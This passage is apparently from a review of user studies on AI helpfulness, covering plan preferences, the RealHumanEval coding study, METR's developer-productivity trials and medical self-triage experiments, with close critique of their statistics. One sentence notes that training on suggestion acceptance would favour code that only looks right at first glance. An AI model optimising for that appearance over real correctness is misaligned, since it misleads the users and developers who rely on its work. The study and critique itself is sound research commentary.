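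Balepur and colleagues may have blamed a user for an error in one of their plans. One failure they attributed to the user was an answer of 81.78 that should have been rounded to 82. A user would get exactly 81.78 by following their plan for a question that asks for the average percentage of kernels that pop in three bags of popcorn. The bags have rates of 80%, 84% and 82%, so the average is 82%. The plan instead tells the user to divide the total number of popped kernels by the total number of kernels, and 184/225 is 81.78%. If this was the question, the user followed the plan faithfully and the plan was wrong. In a question about branches on trees, Balepur and colleagues classed the same confusion as an error in the plan.

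### What the study leaves out

Planorama had no proper control group, so it cannot show how much the plans helped compared with no plan. Participants could write their own plan, and those who did were slower and less accurate, but they had chosen to, so the difference may have other causes. The agent's poor results without a plan are not a fair comparison either, because Balepur and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly when it answered them directly.

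Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two tasks, maths and trivia, chosen because answers are easy to check. They expect helpfulness to be much harder to measure in tasks such as writing. Other reward models or agents might also agree better with users' results than the ones they tested. They point to similar disagreements between preference and help in earlier work, including their own group's study of mnemonics. The models are also old, and a current one could answer most of these questions outright, so few people would now ask for a plan. But users still face the problem of judging instructions before trying them in tasks that a model can't do for them, such as repairing a tap.

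Balepur and colleagues mainly propose training models on what happens when people use the help. Their user study cost $4,000, or about 91 cents per attempt. In the example with success rates of 90% and 80%, raising the label's reliability from 69% to 90% would take about 41 attempts per plan instead of seven. At the same price per attempt, 600 plans would cost around $22,000. To save money, they suggest collecting results only for selected cases, asking experts such as teachers to judge helpfulness, or building agents that simulate people better. A cheaper way to test votes than any of these would be to repeat the comparison between people who got the plan they voted for and people who didn't, since it doesn't need a reliable label for every plan.

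Balepur and colleagues also warn against replacing preferences altogether, because optimising only for helpfulness could lead to a paternalistic "eat your veggies" effect, in which a model gives people what works best by someone else's measure, even if they dislike it. In Planorama that measure was a quick and correct first answer. A person might reasonably choose a slower plan because it teaches them the method or is less tiring to follow, and the study would count that choice as a mistake. Balepur and colleagues would keep helpfulness as the main goal and use preferences to decide how to present the help. This works as long as people share the goal that the developers measured, but their votes may be the only sign that they have a different one.

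## Programming with an assistant: preference, perceived speed and measured speed

Many code editors suggest code as people type, so researchers can record programmers' preferences by logging which suggestions they accept, without asking for votes. They can also run automatic tests to check whether the finished program works, and time how long it took to write. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected all of this from 243 programmers and concluded that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance. That conclusion depends heavily on one unpopular model. There is firmer evidence of a gap between perceived and measured speed. In a 2025 trial, experienced developers believed AI was speeding them up while it was slowing them down.

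### Eight groups with 35 minutes each

RealHumanEval is an early study, and programmers now use far stronger models that can carry out long tasks on their own. For the study, Mozannar and colleagues built an online editor that offers either autocomplete or chat. Autocomplete shows a suggestion in grey when the programmer stops typing for two seconds, and pressing Tab accepts it. With chat, the programmer asks questions in a side window and can copy code from the replies. The study used autocomplete and chat versions of Meta's CodeLlama-7b, the larger CodeLlama-34b and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and a chat version of GPT-4o. Seven groups of programmers each used one of these seven versions, and an eighth group worked without a model.

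The researchers wrote or selected 17 tasks of three kinds: solving short algorithm puzzles (mostly from the HumanEval benchmark), reshaping tables of data, and completing or changing existing code. Each participant had 35 minutes to solve as many tasks as possible from one of five sets, and a solution counted if it passed hidden tests. The models were not given the task descriptions, so participants had to convey what they wanted, as they would at work. About 80% of participants were computer science students, and everyone received a $15 gift card regardless of how well they did.

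People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. The table shows how people with a model compared. Its time and helpfulness figures combine the autocomplete and chat versions of each model.

| Model | Time per task compared with no model | Autocomplete suggestions accepted | Helpfulness rating (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −78 seconds (*p* = 0.04) | 15% | 5.09 |
| CodeLlama-34b | −64 seconds (*p* = 0.12) | 5% | 3.3 |
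| GPT-4o (chat only) | −60 seconds (*p* = 0.10) | – | 6.9 |
| CodeLlama-7b | +10 seconds | 9% | 4.19 |

Only the saving with GPT-3.5 is statistically significant. Assuming the reported *p*-values are accurate, each of the three savings has a margin of error of roughly 70 to 80 seconds, so we cannot tell from this study which of these models saved the most time.

No group completed significantly more tasks than the group without a model. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that 35 minutes was too short for a difference to appear. The time measure may also matter, because it covers only completed tasks. Participants completed 888 tasks at an average of 358 seconds each, which accounts for only about 22 of each person's 35 minutes. They probably spent much of the rest on tasks they never finished, and a model that speeds up easy tasks may not help with one where someone is stuck.

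The effect on speed also varied by type of task. People with a model were 26.3% faster at reshaping tables and 17.1% faster at editing code, but 11.4% slower at the algorithm puzzles. Most of the puzzles came from the benchmark that developers used to compare such models, though Mozannar and colleagues deliberately included some that GPT-3.5 could not solve.

Differences between models on that benchmark were much larger than differences in their users' speed. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher on HumanEval than the chat version of CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a 95% interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. CodeLlama-34b scored only 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b, but its users were 22.8% faster (2.8% to 38.7%). Better models may bring diminishing returns, since no model can shorten the time a person spends reading the task. But the intervals overlap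 so much that moving from CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 may have helped people as much as moving from CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b.

### One unpopular model

The main evidence that preference and performance diverge comes from comparing CodeLlama-34b with CodeLlama-7b. The 34b model saved people about a minute per task and the 7b model saved them no time, yet people accepted fewer of the 34b model's suggestions and rated it less helpful.

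Three models had both an autocomplete and a chat version, which gives three pairs of models to compare. GPT-3.5 beat both CodeLlama models on time saved, acceptance and helpfulness, so preferences favoured the faster model in two of the three pairs. The rank correlation between time saved and acceptance is positive, at 0.5, but a correlation across three models is almost uninformative. The two CodeLlama models did not differ significantly in acceptance (5% against 9%, *p* = 0.19) or in how often people copied code from the chat replies (27% against 29%). Acceptance therefore failed to reveal a difference in speed between them that probably existed, which is a weaker finding than a lack of correlation.

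Mozannar and colleagues planned to have 50 people in each group but had only about 30, so they combined the autocomplete and chat groups for each model. They had preregistered the design but not the analysis. They added GPT-4o when OpenAI released it, after assigning people to the other groups, so its users may have differed from the control group in experience or motivation. The 60-second saving with GPT-4o is therefore weaker evidence than the same saving in a randomised group would be.

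Participants had reasons for disliking CodeLlama-34b. Of the participants who used its autocomplete and suggested improvements, 54% complained that it lacked context, compared with 32% for CodeLlama-7b and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some of its suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat, it took about 10 seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two, and one participant found it quicker to rely on memory. Mozannar and colleagues see this as a sign that incidental factors can sway preferences without affecting productivity. The clock kept running while participants waited, so the measured time saving already accounts for the delay. But waiting is also annoying, and a low rating can accurately reflect that annoyance.

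Comparing chat with autocomplete supports the researchers' conclusion better. People rated chat significantly more helpful (*p* < 0.001), although users of the same model did about equally well with either. Asking a question and getting an answer may feel more like being helped than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion.

A more powerful test would check whether, among the 204 individuals who had a model, those who accepted more suggestions or gave higher ratings also worked faster. It would have to adjust for skill, because weaker programmers may accept more suggestions and still be slower.

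### Accepting code and keeping it

Acceptance is a poor measure of useful help partly because accepting a suggestion takes so little effort. Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it formatted properly in the editor, then delete it or check it later. They also reject suggestions accidentally by continuing to type. Mozannar and colleagues therefore tracked whether each accepted suggestion was still in the code, word for word, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-34b survived more often than those from CodeLlama-7b, which matches the results for time.

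By then the programmer has had a chance to read the code and perhaps run it, so persistence is a later and better-informed judgement than acceptance. It resembles the hindsight rating in the shopping study, but with a delay of seconds. The match with productivity is still weak evidence, because with only three models, a measure unrelated to speed would rank the slowest one last a third of the time by chance.

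Persistence also ignores how often people accept suggestions. If programmers accept 10 of one model's 100 suggestions and 5 of another model's 100, and keep 4 from each, the second model has twice the persistence even though both contributed the same number of suggestions. Because persistence requires an exact match, a suggestion counts as lost if the programmer keeps it but renames a variable. Wrong code can also easily survive for a minute.

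The timing of a suggestion also matters. Programmers could press a key to request a suggestion, and they were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept requested suggestions as ones that appeared automatically. Among requested suggestions, they seemed to accept CodeLlama-34b's more often than CodeLlama-7b's, the reverse of the overall order. CodeLlama-34b's low overall acceptance rate may therefore be due more to interruptions than to the quality of its code.

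Mozannar and colleagues propose using both kinds of record to train models. Training on acceptance alone would favour code that looks right at first glance, a problem familiar from RLHF. Surveys generally find that developers who accept more suggestions report being more productive and more satisfied, according to the review of earlier work in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026). Checking whether those reports of productivity are accurate requires a trial that times the work.

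### A slowdown that felt like a speedup

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip for each task then decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

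The outcome was the change in completion time,

$$S = \frac{E[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{E[\text{time with AI forbidden}]} - 1$$

so a negative number means that AI saved time. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them for accuracy.

| Source of the estimate | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before each task | −24% |
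| Developers' beliefs after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes two hours without AI, the developers expected to need about 91 minutes with it. The measured effect implies that the task would take 143 minutes, but afterwards the developers still believed they had needed only 96.

The developers were fairly good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without. They also reported the actual times themselves, so the data that showed a slowdown came from the same people who believed AI had made them faster. This was possible because each developer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, and had to imagine how long it would have taken the other way.

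Becker and colleagues compared how developers worked with and without AI, using 74 screen recordings that they had labelled in detail. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They also spent somewhat more time idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. The developers' deep knowledge of these projects, which the AI lacked, is a likelier main cause of the slowdown than waiting for replies, which took only 4% of their time. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had many unwritten rules about how things should look, and AI slowed developers down more on the tasks they knew best.

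Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, and many kept using Cursor after the study. Preferring AI can be sensible even if the work takes longer. Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed. The extra lines may have been features and tests or just padding. Either way, their beliefs about speed were wrong, because METR had asked them specifically about time.

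The result applies to a narrow setting. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts it with a trial of GitHub Copilot in which freelancers finished a single self-contained task 56% faster with AI (95% interval 21% to 89%). That task was to write a basic web server with the tests visible, and a model had probably seen a lot of similar code in training. METR's developers instead had to satisfy reviewers on a mature project.

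The study also had only sixteen participants. Each worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out, but other developers might respond to the tools differently. The size of the slowdown also depends on METR's statistical adjustment. The raw average times differed by 34%, partly because the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. METR (2026) gives a 95% interval of 2% to 39% for the adjusted slowdown. Even at the lower end, the developers were wrong by more than 20 percentage points, so the gap between perceived and measured speed is better supported than the slowdown itself.

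### Developers who decline to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that write and test code with little supervision. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they no longer trusted the trial's design.

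METR estimated that AI cut completion time by 18% for the ten returning developers, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more, and by 4% for the new developers (15% less to 9% more). Neither result is statistically significant. METR still thinks that AI sped developers up more by early 2026 than it had a year before, mostly because of what developers said and did when asked to work without it.

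More developers refused to take part than in the first trial, since they would have had to do half their work without AI for $50 an hour. The first trial had paid $150 an hour, so the lower pay probably explains some of the refusals. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they had avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

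This makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks, each of which takes 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours each and the other five to 2, so the total falls from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five to the trial, the measured saving is 10%. METR found other problems that may also understate AI's benefit. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If the abandoned tasks were the longest ones, leaving them out makes working by hand look faster than it is.

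METR describes its estimates as a likely lower bound on the speedup for these developers. This is a reasonable description of the direction of the bias, but chance could have pushed the estimates either way. Developers who ran several agents, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, and it is unclear which way this would shift the estimates.

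A reanalysis of the published data supports the concern about withheld tasks. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI helps, even if they overestimate how much. If the withheld tasks were more extreme examples of the same kind, the true average speedup would be above 6%, but the trial can't show by how much.

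### How much faster programmers are with current agents

Programmers are very probably faster with current agents than without AI, but there is no trustworthy estimate of how much faster. The 19% slowdown no longer describes current tools. By April 2026, METR had early evidence that agents could complete some coding tasks that take weeks. A programmer who can hand over a task like that saves far more than a few per cent of their time on it, but may save nothing when making a delicate change to code they know by heart.

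Programmers report large gains from using an assistant. In a survey that METR (2026) ran from February to April 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median speedup of 3 times, or finishing tasks in a third of the time. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR examined seven people who reported gains in value of at least 10 times on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

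AI can greatly speed up a task while adding little value, even if people judge both accurately. Suppose an agent builds a dashboard in one hour that would have taken a researcher ten. The speedup is tenfold, but the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI, and the project may hardly benefit. The more people use AI for such tasks, the higher their reported speedup will be. METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long the tasks in 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work would have taken without AI. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across seven people, and METR treats its figure as a soft upper bound because such tasks can inflate it.

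Records of what programmers produce show smaller gains. Murphy-Hill and colleagues at Microsoft estimated that engineers there who adopted command-line agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they would have otherwise. This gain is on top of any from the older AI tools the engineers already had, but the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents. Microsoft owns GitHub, which sells one of the two tools in the study.

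*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed about 700 firms up to March 2026 and compared those that adopted AI agents earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. Agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% and the lines of code by 30%. The number of finished pieces of work, such as completed features, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and reviewers asked for revisions more often. A programmer at such a firm could be right that they write code much faster, even if the firm delivers little more than before. These results are averages over whole firms, including people who barely used the agents, so some individuals could still have gained a lot.

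Even a merged pull request may only show that its author was satisfied with it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied 297 users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 who had to switch models, mostly to an older Claude model, when Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days in June 2026. With Fable 5, the share of their pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher (interval: 1.4 points lower to 4.3 higher). But they were already merging 92.7% before Fable 5 came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who wrote them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. Such a merge is closer to a user accepting a suggestion than to code passing a hidden test. The measure would also miss any time that Fable 5 saved on each change, unless people used that time to make more changes.

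METR's newest experiment, reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), compared two AI models, so nobody had to give up AI. Researchers randomly assigned people to Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had the same task, nobody could withhold the tasks that suited AI best. The result covers only one task, though, and an agent can keep checking its score on that task as it works, which is probably where a stronger model helps most. The experiment also didn't measure how much faster either group was than people without AI. To measure that, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments at higher pay,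 in the hope that more developers will agree to go without AI for a while.

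## Medical self-assessment with a chatbot

A programmer can run tests to check a chatbot's code fix, but someone with a bad headache has to describe it without knowing which details matter, then decide what to do about a reply that may list several illnesses. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well people manage this by giving medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in the UK. When the language models received a whole scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. People who used a search engine or any other source they liked did better than those using the models.

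The three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+) date from 2024, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. A stronger model doesn't necessarily close this gap, because part of it depends on what users type and how they interpret the reply.

### Ten scenarios with agreed answers

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each one described the symptoms, the person's way of life and their medical history. It also included facts that had no bearing on the case, so participants had to work out what was relevant. They then answered two questions:

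- What healthcare service do you need? The options were self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the accident and emergency department, and an ambulance.
- Why? Participants had to name all the medical conditions they considered relevant.

The three doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on the best service, and only that answer counted as correct. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case, along with serious "red flag" conditions. Bean and colleagues merged the four lists and counted a participant's answer to the second question as correct if it included at least one condition from the merged list. Software matched the answers to the list, allowing for misspellings, and made four mistakes in a check against 200 answers scored by hand.

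Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each, with at most two scenarios per person. Three groups each had one of the models, without knowing which, and had to use it at least once per scenario. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site.

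### From the model to the user's answer

| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | < 34.5% | < 34.5% | < 34.5% |

The average falls by about 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 from the second to the third. So the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. Command R+ mentioned one most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. Their results do overlap with those of Llama 3's users.

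Users had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were on the list. Picking suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so users were only slightly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad.

Some of the drop from 94.9% probably comes from the scoring, which favoured long lists because an answer needed only one match and wrong guesses weren't penalised. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If each condition named has a 38.7% chance of being right, and the chances are independent, a list of five would contain at least one correct condition 91% of the time. A model that lists many conditions could therefore score far above a person who names one or two, even if its individual suggestions were no better.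 This doesn't affect the comparison with the control group, whose members also wrote their own short answers.

To find out what went wrong in the conversations, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. With so few transcripts, this gives only a rough estimate of how common the problem is (the 95% interval is about 34% to 72%). Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several users asked mainly closed questions, such as whether the problem could be stress, and got narrow answers.

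*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a case ready for diagnosis the "preformulation gap". Doctors are trained to deal with this gap. The paper cites a classic study in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's history, matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients. In a benchmark, the model receives a history that someone has already taken and written up.

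The models also made mistakes of their own. Two gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. Two others focused on a single term, such as "Saudi Arabia", that was not central to the case. One recommended calling both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

In one example, two people described symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage to GPT-4o in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, and they mention in their summary of the study that answers could change when a user said a headache had come on "suddenly". Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleed, so a doctor would also take the word seriously, but would ask about onset if the patient didn't mention it.

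In one of the better conversations, the user steered the model away from its mistake and reached the right conclusion. In another, the user withheld some details to test the model's suggestions against them. This is a sensible way to check an adviser, but it also gives the adviser less information.

### Compared with searching

The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the three chatbot groups combined (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). For example, if 33% of chatbot users named one, about 46% of the control group would have done so. The control group was also 1.57 times more likely to name a red-flag condition. Chance is unlikely to explain these differences.

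The choice of service matters more to a patient, and the groups did not differ significantly on it. Overall, 43.0% of responses were correct, compared with 20% for random guessing. The margin of error for comparing each model with the control group is nearly 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed a chatbot improving or worsening people's choices by several points. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

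The models were also much worse at choosing the right service than at naming conditions. Alone, GPT-4o was right 64.7% of the time, Command R+ 55.5% and Llama 3 48.8%. Even if communication had been perfect and users had copied the model's choice, they would have been right only about 56% of the time on average, compared with the 44.2% or less that they achieved. This loss is far smaller than the loss for conditions, and for Llama 3 the difference was not significant.

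### Whether users could tell

After the task, Bean and colleagues asked participants how likely they would be to recommend language models to friends and family. People who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend them for medical purposes (*p* < 0.0001), even though they had named fewer relevant conditions and chosen the right service no more often. The Llama 3 and Command R+ groups did not differ significantly from the control group. So the recommendations did not reflect whether a chatbot had been more useful than searching. Participants could not compare the two, since nobody told them the right answers and each person used only one kind of help.

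Participants tended to be more confident in their choice of service when it was correct. This doesn't show that they could judge the chatbot, because someone who recognises the symptoms of a cold will be confident and correct whatever source they use. Bean and colleagues also asked how much participants trusted language models, but the article doesn't compare trust with accuracy.

In a much smaller experiment, *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of patients. The laypeople rated every model favourably and hardly distinguished between them. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete. The lay group was too small to establish much, and most were educated people in their twenties, but a developer who trained on ratings like theirs might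 get simpler answers that leave out something important.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. Each question mentioned a condition on the doctors' lists. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with the results of the people who used that model. The model's exam score was higher in all 30 comparisons for identifying conditions and in 26 of 30 for choosing a service. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

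Higher exam scores would be unsurprising, since multiple-choice questions contain the answer. But the scores were also largely uncorrelated with people's results, which is more serious because it means they couldn't be used to predict which scenarios users would find hard. Small samples may have contributed to this, since only six questions matched the tinnitus scenario and ten matched the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario. One lucky answer could shift a model's score by 10 percentage points or more.

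The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o. It received the scenario, both questions and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, then consulted one of the three models. Across 300 conversations, these simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right service 57.3% of the time. The models alone chose the right service 56.3% of the time, so simulation would have missed the drop in accuracy among real users on that question. Simulated users were less accurate than the models alone at naming conditions, but the drop was far larger for real users.

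Bean and colleagues then used regression to see whether scenarios that were easier for simulated patients were also easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients did 10 points better, people also did 10 points better, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship.

| Model consulted | Slope for conditions | Slope for service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
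| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

For conditions, the simulation gave no useful indication of where people would struggle. The slopes for service are harder to interpret. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients were either right all ten times or wrong all ten times, while people's results varied much more. If people succeed 30% of the time where simulated patients always fail and 60% where they always succeed, the slope is only 0.3, even though the simulation has picked out the easier scenarios perfectly. The simulated patients may therefore have been somewhat better at ranking scenarios than the slopes imply. They were still poor at predicting how many people would get the answer wrong. (Whether simulated users work better in other tasks is a question for the next section.)

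### Patients on paper

None of the participants was ill. They read about symptoms that someone else had already noticed and described, which should have made it easier to give the model a full account. But they could answer a follow-up question, such as whether pain got worse after eating, only if the scenario included that detail. A person in real pain would know the answer, and would have a stronger reason to keep asking questions than a fixed payment of £2.25. Some of these differences would help real patients and others would hinder them, so the study doesn't show whether real patients would do better or worse than the participants.

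Because the control group was free to search, the study is more useful for deciding whether chatbots should replace what people already do, but it can't show whether a chatbot is better than no help. The scenarios may also have suited people who searched. The doctors drafted them from official British clinical guidance, and the possible answers were British health services, which the NHS website has advice on using. A chatbot might compare more favourably in a country without such a website, or for rarer illnesses that are harder to look up.

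Bean and colleagues calculated their intervals as if all 2,400 responses were independent, although most people gave two. This matters less here than in studies with many tasks per person. If two responses from one person correlate at 0.3, the interval for the control group's advantage widens only from 1.45–2.13 to about 1.4–2.2. How the result would carry over to other illnesses is less certain, because the study used only ten scenarios.

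Technical problems and dropout are also unlikely to explain the result. The researchers replaced 98 people because GPT-4o or Llama 3 failed to respond. Another 101 dropped out during the task, between 20 and 30 from each group. The researchers preregistered the analysis of the human experiment but added the tests of the models alone afterwards.

### A symptom checker that improved decisions

In Bean's study, people could fail because they described the case badly or because they misjudged the reply. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, removed the first possibility by obtaining the advice in advance. They gave each of 600 people in Germany one of 27 descriptions that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and treating the symptoms themselves. They then saw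 the advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks structured questions, and chose again.

The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's advice and went from 54.8% to 54.2% with ChatGPT's. The difference between the two groups was significant. Kopka and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so answering the same question twice can't by itself explain the difference.

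Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could safely treat at home. Before seeing any advice, participants in the Ada group recognised only 13.1% of these cases, and those in the ChatGPT group recognised 16.3%. Ada raised the figure to 36.9%, while ChatGPT lowered it to 8.1%. ChatGPT may have helped with emergencies, where correct decisions rose from 68.2% to 90.9%. However, the change was not significant, and the percentages imply that the comparison included only 22 people.

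In this trial, ChatGPT received every description in full and still didn't improve decisions, so poor descriptions by users can't fully explain chatbots' disappointing results. Long lists of possible illnesses may be one reason. In interviews with 24 other people, who used the tools themselves, some said such a list confused them and they decided to see a doctor quickly. One had been fairly sure that the case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the most serious diagnoses first.

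Kopka and colleagues also report how often people followed correct advice, but these figures don't fit the rest of their results. They say 38 people in the ChatGPT group switched from a wrong decision to a correct one after correct advice. But only 50 people in that group changed their decision, and the number of correct decisions fell slightly, so no more than 24 can have switched from wrong to correct. The figures for Ada have a similar problem. It is therefore unclear how much of ChatGPT's failure was due to bad advice and how much to people ignoring good advice.

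Ada's success doesn't apply to symptom checkers in general, because Kopka and colleagues chose it as one of the best. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies, in which symptom checkers' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Language models alone scored between 57.8% and 76.0%, and laypeople between 47.3% and 62.4%.

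### People using newer models

It is unknown whether the gap between models and their users has narrowed since 2024. A limited search found no published trial that compared laypeople's medical decisions with and without help from a model released in 2025 or 2026. People now get advice from systems very different from those of 2024. *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026) identifies Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as the free models in the two most widely used chat assistants, but it tests them on simulated patients.

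The most relevant trial has finished, but the search found no published results. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (2025), registered as NCT07250516, enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025. According to Syfrah's (2025) copy of the registry entry, each participant read one of 48 scenarios and gave a first answer without help. They then used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 or r1, and answered again. The researchers also gave the scenarios to four models alone and to 33 physicians.

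This design avoids one weakness of Bean's study, because participants could name at most three conditions and so nobody gained an advantage from a long list. But the researchers registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after it ended, so the registration doesn't prove that they chose the outcomes before seeing the data. They also excluded people who finished in under 180 seconds in the search group and under 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group. Someone who took five minutes would count in the search group but not in the DeepSeek group, which could make DeepSeek look better if the fastest users made the most mistakes.

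Newer models tested on their own have had mixed results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool OpenAI launched in January 2026, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, blame the test's exam-like format, which made the tool choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. They tested five other models from early 2026 on 17 scenarios of their own. The models were 63.6% accurate in the exam format and 70.1% accurate when they replied freely to messages written as a patient might write them.

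In one case, an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro was wrong in all 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, but recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words. Bean and colleagues also made the models choose from fixed options when testing them without users, so the 56.3% for choosing a service may understate how good the models' ordinary advice was, and therefore how much of it users lost. Still, 70.1% is within the range that Kopka's review found for earlier models, although the scenarios differ. Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote all the messages themselves, and nobody had to act on the replies.

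Developers can try to reduce the loss at the start of a conversation by having the chatbot ask about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) tested such a chatbot with 130 people who had health questions of their own. They preferred it to the model it was based on, and rated it as more helpful and better tailored to them, with more relevant questions. This is encouraging, but the comparison measured people's opinions of the conversation, not whether they then made better decisions.

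A Google chatbot has also taken medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the preset safety rules, though they corrected or added to as many as six. The study, funded by Google's parent company, shows that such interviews can work under close supervision. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the interviews left patients better off.

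## Whether benchmarks, simulated users and model judges can stand in for participants

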